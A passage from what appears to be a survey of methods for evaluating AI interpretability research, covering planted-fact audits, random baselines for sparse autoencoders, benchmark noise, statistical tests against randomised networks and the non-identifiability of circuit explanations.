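Planting facts takes work, so researchers may use published findings as the answer key instead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the components of a circuit and describes what each one does. They compared its descriptions with those in six earlier studies by human researchers. The agent seemed competitive, but so did a simpler system that read one fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments.

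Some of the answers in the key turned out to be doubtful. One earlier study described a component as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that disagreed with the published label could have been right.

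*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly correct. A tester who had used either of the first two as an answer key would have marked part of the correct explanation as an error.

The language model may also have seen the published answers in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary and John task, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. This memorisation would have been easy to miss, because during the tests Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and its answers were imperfect and mostly used different terms from the original paper's. For another task, it guessed a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

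The team mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to see how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it was using the results to some extent. With less scrambling, its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that it remembered the answers or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need an answer key. If two attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, do the same job, then replacing one head's weights with the other's should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They used this to check whether an agent had grouped the heads sensibly. On GPT-2's version of the Mary and John task, the human researchers' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28, where higher scores mean that heads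 in the same group are more interchangeable. The test can show that two heads belong together, but it doesn't check whether the description of what they do is correct.

### How far a good result carries

Planted facts let a tester call an explanation wrong with more confidence than any other test in use. Generalising from them is difficult because a planted fact may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that develops throughout training may be more spread out. The planting method can also favour a particular tool. In *AuditBench*, text completion with generated prompts succeeded in over 80% of audits on models trained on documents, probably because completing a text closely resembles how those models learned the behaviour.

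A planted fact can also be harder to find than a natural one. Zhou and colleagues' networks rely entirely on a cue that may be only a slight change in hue, which few real classifiers do. A method that fails on these networks could still be useful for finding faults that involve whole objects.

A method that detects one kind of fact about a model may not detect another. A saliency map can show that a tag in an image matters, but it can't show that a model flatters its users. Even among visual cues, the methods that found a tag struggled to detect a blurred background. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model to use a known cue similar to the one they are worried about, then check that their method finds it. A successful dry run supports a claim only about that kind of cue and model, but that may be enough for an engineer.

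Showing that a method works in general would require testing it on a much wider variety of planted facts and models. The planted facts should include visible and subtle cues, cues whose absence matters, steps in a computation, and behaviours that appear only in certain situations. Researchers should plant them in several ways and in several kinds of model, and confirm each one without using an interpretation method. They should also include models with nothing planted. Without such a model for comparison, the saliency maps that highlighted an ignored tag would have looked successful. Someone other than the method's designers should choose the final set of test models after the method is fixed, and the auditors should not know what, if anything, was planted in each one.

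The number of different behaviours tested matters more than the number of runs. Suppose a tool found all 14 behaviours in a benchmark, and those 14 were a random sample of the behaviours an auditor cares about. At 95% confidence, the tool could still miss up to 19% of such behaviours, since $0.81^{14} \approx 0.05$. Running each audit 16 times would not narrow this range, because every run would test the same 14 behaviours.

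The evidence should also include natural faults, even though nobody knows the right answers for them in advance. A researcher can use the method to form a suspicion and then test it by other means, as Selvaraju and colleagues did when they retrained their classifier of doctors and nurses. A record of every such suspicion and whether it proved right would show whether a method's success on planted facts carries over to the faults that engineers meet.

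## Comparing methods with random baselines

Planted facts show whether an interpretation is right, but few models have them. For other models researchers rely on scores, and a score of 0.90 means little without knowing what a worthless interpretation would score. A random baseline provides that number. The tester replaces learned parts of the model or the method with random ones and calculates the score again. Adebayo and colleagues did something similar in 2018 when they compared heatmaps from trained and random networks. More recent work applies the idea to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret a language model's internal activations.

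### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single entries often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation: the model has more features than entries, and it stores each feature $j$ as a direction $f_j$ in the space of activations. Only a few features are active at a time, so an activation $x$ is a sum in which most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero:

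$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and the amounts. Its encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

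$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each token, and BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more features than others.

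Suppose an activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature even if the model had stored two separate facts. A good reconstruction from few features therefore does not guarantee that the model itself uses those features.

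### Four ways to score the features

Explained variance measures the reconstruction:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation.

Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. One language model reads the texts that activate the feature most and writes a description, such as "words for measurements". A second model uses the description to judge new examples. In detection, it predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it checks whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description.

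Sparse probing tests whether a concept, such as positive sentiment, corresponds to one or a few features. The tester finds the features that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it, then measures how accurately a simple classifier can label new texts using only those features.

Causal editing tests whether changing features changes the model's output as intended. For example, the tester encodes the activation for "Paris", replaces some of its features with those for "Tokyo", and decodes the result. The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. RAVEL, a common version of this test, averages a score for changing the intended fact and a score for keeping the other facts unchanged.

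### A language model with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained and random language models. They used five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made three random versions of each. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as in the trained model. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. The third used Pythia's weights from before training began.

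As a control, they replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, so the same word had a different embedding each time it occurred. They trained separate autoencoders for each version of the model on 100 million tokens of text. Llama 3.1 70B then described and scored 100 features from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing.

Features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, and much better than those from the control. Detection gave a similar result. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models.

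A likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to each word. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ stay active, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for a single word. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

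The features themselves did differ. One feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to "trainers" both in a text about tennis coaches and in an advertisement for running shoes. A feature from the trained model responded to "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", and its description mentioned economic growth and business.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating the entropy of each feature's activation over words, which is low if the feature responds to only a few words. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Some of the trained models' features had both high entropy and good interpretability scores, so a description could predict a feature's activation well even when the feature responded to many different words.

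Defenders of sparse autoencoders made much the same point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One argued that features for single words are the easiest to score because the description "active on this word" is easy to apply. The discussion also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. The autoencoder found many single-word features, such as one for "nature", but the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the words alone.

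Heap and colleagues agree that autoencoders may well capture something learned, but write that a high average interpretability score does not prove it. With the random model, the features changed but the score hardly did, so the weakness is in the score more than in the method.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. They used three baselines:

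- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder can learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point is at least 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that determine what activates each feature. It can learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

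In the main experiment, they trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing.

No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The table gives results for BatchTopK, averaged over three random seeds.

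| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder came closest on reconstruction, interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder came closest on probing. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

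Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, which is a little too strong. Across two designs and three model layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. But many of the differences were small for a method that is supposed to discover a model's real features.

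### What the baselines can still learn

A near-tie could mean that the score is a poor measure, that the fully trained autoencoder learned little of value, or that the baseline learned a good deal through its unfrozen parts. The third possibility seems to explain much of the soft-frozen decoder's result.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 directions being able to reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature is less than $10^{-315}$. This is correct for random starting directions, but a direction can be useful without coming that close. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. If a decoder direction starts at right angles to a feature, it can turn towards the feature until their similarity is

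$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

without breaking the limit. That is about thirty times the typical value for random directions, so this baseline is far from random after training.

The editing score fell as the limit on this movement was tightened, while the probing score barely changed. With minimum similarities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 to the starting directions, the editing scores were 0.73, 0.71 and 0.68, and the probing scores were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.64. With directions of the same kind completely frozen, the editing score was 0.56 and the probing score was 0.67. Editing therefore seems to depend on what the decoder learns, while probing hardly does.

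The tests also involve some learning. A probe selects the best feature from tens of thousands, and some features in a dictionary that large will match a concept by chance. In the editing test, the tester trains a mask to select which features to transfer. The frozen decoder's directions may contain information too, because the ones used in the table were drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

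Some ties on editing also fail to show whether the baseline is good, because the trained autoencoder does hardly better than no edit at all. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone, an average of 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.51, and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. One baseline on Llama-3-8B had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing.

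Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as a new design and comparing each score separately. This is sensible because the baselines remove different things. Beating a frozen decoder shows that learning the directions helped, and beating a frozen encoder shows that learning when to activate each feature helped.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested directly whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. They generated artificial activations with 100 entries each, combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time. They then trained four autoencoder designs with exactly 3,200 features and the correct number active. They counted a true direction as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

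In the easier setting, every true feature was equally common. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, and two other designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

In the harder setting, a few features were common and many were rare, as seems to be the case in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common. Rare features contribute little to the average activation, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance without recovering them. But a user looking for a hidden fault may care most about a rare feature.

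This experiment shows that a dictionary can have high explained variance and still be mostly wrong. It doesn't show how much of a real dictionary is wrong, because the features in a language model are not independent random directions. TopK's advantage may also be specific to artificial data, since frozen versions of TopK came close to the fully trained version on Gemma-2-2B.

Rare features can become less reliable even as reconstruction improves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often an active feature stayed active after they paraphrased the text. When they raised the number of features allowed per token from 32 to 128, the reconstruction error fell, but the share of rare features that stayed active also fell, from 64.5% to 49.7%. Many rare features only just make it into the top $k$, so a small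 change in wording can push them out. Some of these features may correctly track wording and so should change with it, but that would not explain why they become less stable when the limit is raised.

### How reliable the scores are

A small gap between a method and its baseline is hard to interpret if the score varies from run to run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured this variation for SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds on one autoencoder for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and calculated how far apart the scores of two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

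For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69, so a single comparison could not establish a gap of that size. Averaging over three seeds, as Korznikov and colleagues did, reduces the noise. For automated interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, which is smaller than the gap between 0.90 and 0.87. This suggests the fully trained autoencoder had a small real advantage, though the two studies did not use identical procedures.

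Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with known features and checked whether the scores rose with the quality of the dictionary. For features the autoencoders could be expected to learn, probing scores tracked dictionary quality fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task. This is evidence against dismissing probing altogether because of the near-ties. However, probing with 16 features did little to separate the better dictionaries. Almost every autoencoder was more than 99% accurate on single features, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

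Two other SAEBench scores failed more seriously. Spurious correlation removal measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when the tester deletes features linked to an attribute such as gender. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the features for one category, such as a profession, harms only the classifier for that category. At its standard setting, its correlation with dictionary quality was about zero. When the tester deleted 500 features, both scores also fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

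The most reliable score was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5, which reduced the threshold for one feature to 0.004. Even this version did not reliably distinguish autoencoders of the same design with different settings.

Interpretability scores also depend on choices unrelated to the autoencoder. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. On all four measures tested, these choices together affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. In one test on Pythia-160M, where a language model predicted a feature's activation on each token, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%.

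Fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues mainly used, was the least reliable measure. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores came from stable differences between features, compared with over 80% for detection. This noise is mostly a problem for choosing individual features by their scores. Heap and colleagues compared averages, which were much steadier, so the noise is unlikely to explain why trained and random models scored alike.

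### Scoring an explanation without reading it

Another baseline does not change the model or the autoencoder and ignores the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for clues to the right answer in how researchers build the test examples. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their descriptions, stores the results of fuzzing tests. When a feature is active, its software marks only the most strongly activating tokens, an average of 1.9 per example for the GPT-2 features Chen studied. When the feature is inactive, the software marks more tokens, 3.6 on average, and the same number in every inactive example in a test.

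A simple rule can therefore classify an example as inactive whenever it has the number of marks used on inactive examples. On 1,001 stored tests covering 500 features, the rule's accuracy, averaged over active and inactive examples, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The rule requires the number of marks on inactive examples, but a version that estimated this number from the largest count in each test still reached 0.902 on 500 new GPT-2 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. It had no clear advantage on a small set of Gemma features.

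The fact that a shortcut exists doesn't prove that the language models used it. Chen rebuilt the examples so that the number and position of the marks no longer revealed the answer, and the score of one of the original models, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. A comparison of two dictionaries also gave almost the same result. These findings give no reason to think that published rankings are wrong, but a score of 0.84 on the original examples is still not evidence by itself that a description is good.

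Chen proposes a stricter standard, under which a score should beat every rule that ignores the description and should lose that lead when the tester swaps in descriptions of other features. One commercial model came close to meeting it on text windows cut at random positions. The average correlation between its predictions and the real activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with swapped ones.

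This standard tests whether a description fits a feature, but not whether the language model learned the feature. The feature for "trainers" in the untrained Pythia could easily pass, because a description such as "the word 'trainers'" would be correct. To attribute a feature to training, a tester also needs the comparison with a random model.

### A task where the trained dictionary wins

On some tasks a trained autoencoder clearly beats a random dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses autoencoder features to match corresponding entries, for example in two biomedical vocabularies. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so it is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The baseline was a random encoder with the same number of features, 131,072, and about the same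 average number active. Both versions gave extra weight to rare features. On the biomedical tasks the trained autoencoder led by 0.10 to 0.13, and the random one did worse than the original activations.

The researchers had decided in advance that if the random dictionary came within noise of the trained one on at least 8 of 16 comparisons, they would attribute the result to the weighting of sparse features rather than to what the autoencoder had learned. The random dictionary was at a disadvantage because its active features were less evenly spread and 11% of its features were never active on a sample of the data. A better-matched baseline might have narrowed the gap.

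The trained dictionary's lead on these tasks is good evidence that its features contain useful information random ones lack. But features can be useful for matching even if the language model doesn't compute with them. A researcher who wants to explain the model's behaviour still needs to change the features and check that the model's output changes as predicted.

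## Statistical and reporting standards for interpretation claims

When an interpretation beats a random baseline, researchers still need to know whether it did so by chance and whether a quite different interpretation would have scored just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat interpretations as statistical estimates, by measuring how uncertain each one is and testing it against stated alternatives.

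### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. When they analysed the scan with the standard methods of the time, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict emotional situations.

The mistake was to run many tests without correcting for their number. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If they test 1,000 unrelated points in a brain, about 50 will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 points would have to meet a threshold of 0.005%.

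Interpretability researchers search layers, neurons and features for patterns. For *Dead Salmons*, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive, although the model had learned nothing. After a correction for multiple tests, these correlations would probably no longer be significant. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, proposes that statisticians develop such corrections for circuit research, where a researcher may screen thousands of neurons.

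The correction would not remove a second result. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of the sentences better than chance. This was probably not luck, because a random network still responds consistently to each word, and a word such as "superb" is a good sign that a review is positive. The probe's accuracy was therefore real, but it was not evidence of what the model had learned.

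### Four ways an interpretation can fail

*Dead Salmons* sorts the problems into four kinds. Estimation error is variation from the random seed, the data or the settings, and it includes the false correlations in the random BERT. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, no weighted sum of two inputs can describe a network that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The last kind is a mismatch between what a researcher measured and what she claims, as when she concludes from a probe's accuracy that the model computes sentiment.

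*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between evidence and claims with language models that refuse harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from one layer's activations, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new kind of attack. The paper recommends that researchers state what quantity they are estimating, what changes they made to the model, and which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish.

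Ordinary statistical care reduces estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatches. But *Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because more precise measurements do not remove it.

### Scoring an explanation by the questions it answers

To make these ideas exact, *Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain neuron were forced to 1. She answers each question from the explanation alone and compares the answer with what the network really does. The explanation's score is its average error:

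$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

Here $q(N)$ is the true answer to question $q$ for network $N$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer worked out from explanation $e$, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\mu$ weights the questions. Misspecification means the lowest possible score is still high, and non-identifiability means several explanations share the lowest score.

A very small network from the paper shows how this works. Its input is 0 or 1, here equally often. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The possible explanations are the circuits containing neither node, one node, or both, with any missing node set to 0. The table gives each circuit's average error on three equally weighted questions.

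| Circuit | What is the output? | What if A is forced to 1? | What if B is forced to 1? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1/6 |
| B only | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1/6 |
| Both nodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who asks only the first question cannot distinguish the last three circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves the circuits with only A and only B tied, and discards the only circuit that describes the whole mechanism. The other two questions distinguish all three. For example, when A is forced to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0 for an input of 0.

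Adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never create new ones. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which questions will distinguish between rival explanations, since a backup route may become active only in certain contexts. The framework also does not prevent a researcher from choosing questions that favour her preferred explanation, but readers can see the choice if she reports it.

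### The test against random networks

*Dead Salmons* also turns the random baseline into a formal test. The tester applies the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 stands for the real network. If the real network were no different from the random ones, each of the $B + 1$ networks would be equally likely to score highest. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 random versions and 0.0099 for 100. Twenty versions are just enough for a single test at the 5% level. A tester who examined each of BERT's 12 layers and applied the Bonferroni correction would need a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random versions.

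The test covered three kinds of probe and compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions of the network each time. When the probes used 1,000 sentences to predict sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. BERT's lead over them grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have found a significant difference, so this result does not prove that BERT does not represent sentiment. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

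The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. Using only the trained embeddings, it explained about 45% of the variation. The random versions of the model kept these embeddings, and the probe still explained about 38% after their last layer. The trained layers did slightly better, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. Most of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings, and a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have wrongly attributed it to the later layers.

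This example also shows that the result depends on what the tester randomises. Keeping the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything, while randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference.

*Dead Salmons* calls passing this test a low bar. Two explanations with the same score get the same p-value, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them. How much this matters depends on how many explanations share the best score.

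### Thousands of perfect explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A test of every possible subnetwork, each run on its own, found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average without contradicting the activations, for a total of 45,543 readings.

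They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they recorded the neurons' values for one input, inserted them while the network processed another, and checked whether the output was what the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, and between them there were 159 ways to assign steps to neurons.

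Some of these explanations don't disagree about anything important. Méloux and colleagues list the matches for another XOR network, and two of the algorithms use the same neurons. In one, a neuron is labeled "at least one input is 1", and in the other it is labeled "neither input is 1", which only swaps the meanings of 0 and 1. But each algorithm also had two possible locations, because either of two neurons could carry out this step, so there is a real ambiguity about where it takes place.

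Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The search that started from circuits found no network with exactly one explanation. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

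The demanding tasks of a language model may allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues could not count all the explanations in a large network, but they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Any of these circuits can be joined to the rest of the network, so the whole network has at least that many.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

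The usual claim about a circuit is that a small part of a model carries out a certain task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
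- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection added at random.

The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four found in trained transformers. One of the four repeats earlier text, predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The others complete the documentation of Python functions, predict "Mary" after sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and choose a year later than one already mentioned.

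| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating earlier text | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The circuits that failed were still much better than random ones. The Mary and John circuit and the later-year circuit each matched the full model more closely than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model. Both were also larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the first and about half from the second without making them less faithful.

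Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes if the data show no significant departure from the ideal, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real departure.

A failure can also come from the model rather than from a badly chosen circuit. In the network with nodes A and B, a circuit with only A is incomplete because B can still do the task alone, while a circuit with both nodes is not minimal because either one can be removed without changing the output. No circuit in that network can meet all three ideals.

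### What researchers should report

*Dead Salmons* asks researchers to report:

- the behaviour and inputs they are explaining, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error
- how large the error of the chosen explanation is
- whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and all of them if there are several
- how much the result varies with the random seed, the data and the choices made in the analysis
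- how the result compares with random networks or other suitable controls
- whether the claim is about description, prediction, causes or a mechanism, with its assumptions and the alternatives that remain

A researcher who had asked only about the output of the network with nodes A and B would therefore report that either node is enough, not that A produces the output. The list is meant for claims that a researcher has tested, not for exploratory work, which produces ideas to test later.

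*Dead Salmons* argues that these practices need not take much time or compute. Nobody has to retrain the network, some controls take no more than one forward pass, and researchers can measure variation by resampling activations they have already stored. This is true for probes, which train quickly, but less so for sparse autoencoders, because 20 random versions of the network would require training 20 new autoencoders. A person who interprets the results would also have to interpret those from the random versions, ideally without knowing which were random.

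### Whether better methods or useful results would be enough

Interpretation research needs both better methods and better statistics. To the objection that it needs better methods, not more statistics, *Dead Salmons* replies that many recent improvements are themselves statistical remedies, such as limiting how flexible a probe can be or adding a random baseline. Other faults require a change to the method itself. Because Grad-CAM averages gradients, it marks regions a network cannot use, and HiResCAM corrects this by changing the formula. A test against random networks is a poor way to find this fault, since Grad-CAM's maps do depend on the weights.

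Others hold that a network runs one true algorithm, so there must be a single correct explanation. Even if they are right, we still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives. The network with nodes A and B has a definite mechanism, and forcing the nodes to 1 revealed it. When several explanations fit the evidence, one of them may still be correct, and the evidence may be too weak to identify it.

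A third view is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need the explanation to be unique. *Dead Salmons* largely shares this view, but points out that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no control and no estimate of uncertainty. The ten guesses allowed in *AuditBench* raised the same problem.

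Joshi and colleagues add that a method can work on the prompts a researcher tested and fail on others. An engineer may not mind if she can measure the improvement on her own task. A regulator usually has to judge how a model will behave in untested situations, and knowing why the explanation worked helps with that.

### Other proposals from 2026

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men. One neuron leads the model to choose the masculine form in Spanish, and it could be responding either to doctors or to men. Both readings fit the training data, but they predict different behavior from the neuron for female doctors and for men in other jobs. Only the first reading would mean that the model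 infers gender from profession.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all three. Attention weights meet none. Probing is rated reproducible, but "maybe" falsifiable and "maybe" predictive. Sparse autoencoders are rated not reproducible and get "maybe" on the other two standards. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions using concepts that experts have labelled, are rated falsifiable but not predictive, and get "maybe" on reproducibility.

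These ratings are broad judgements, not measurements. They also show why it is better to assess individual claims than whole families of methods. A probe on a randomly initialised BERT could reach similar accuracy on every run, and the claim that the model had learned about sentiment would still be false.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that gave believable but misleading numbers during research into how language models refuse requests. One was meant to test whether the direction for refusal overlapped with a set of directions for moral content. But directions already known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47 on this measure, while the top 5% of random directions scored above about 0.56. The measure could not detect moral content at that position in the text, so a low score for refusal would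 have been uninformative.

In another case, the contributions assigned to a model's components added up to about three times the true total. The original check required only that the sum be at least 90% of the true total, so the result passed. Reblitz-Richardson added an upper limit of 110% and traced the excess to a normalisation step that the calculation had skipped.

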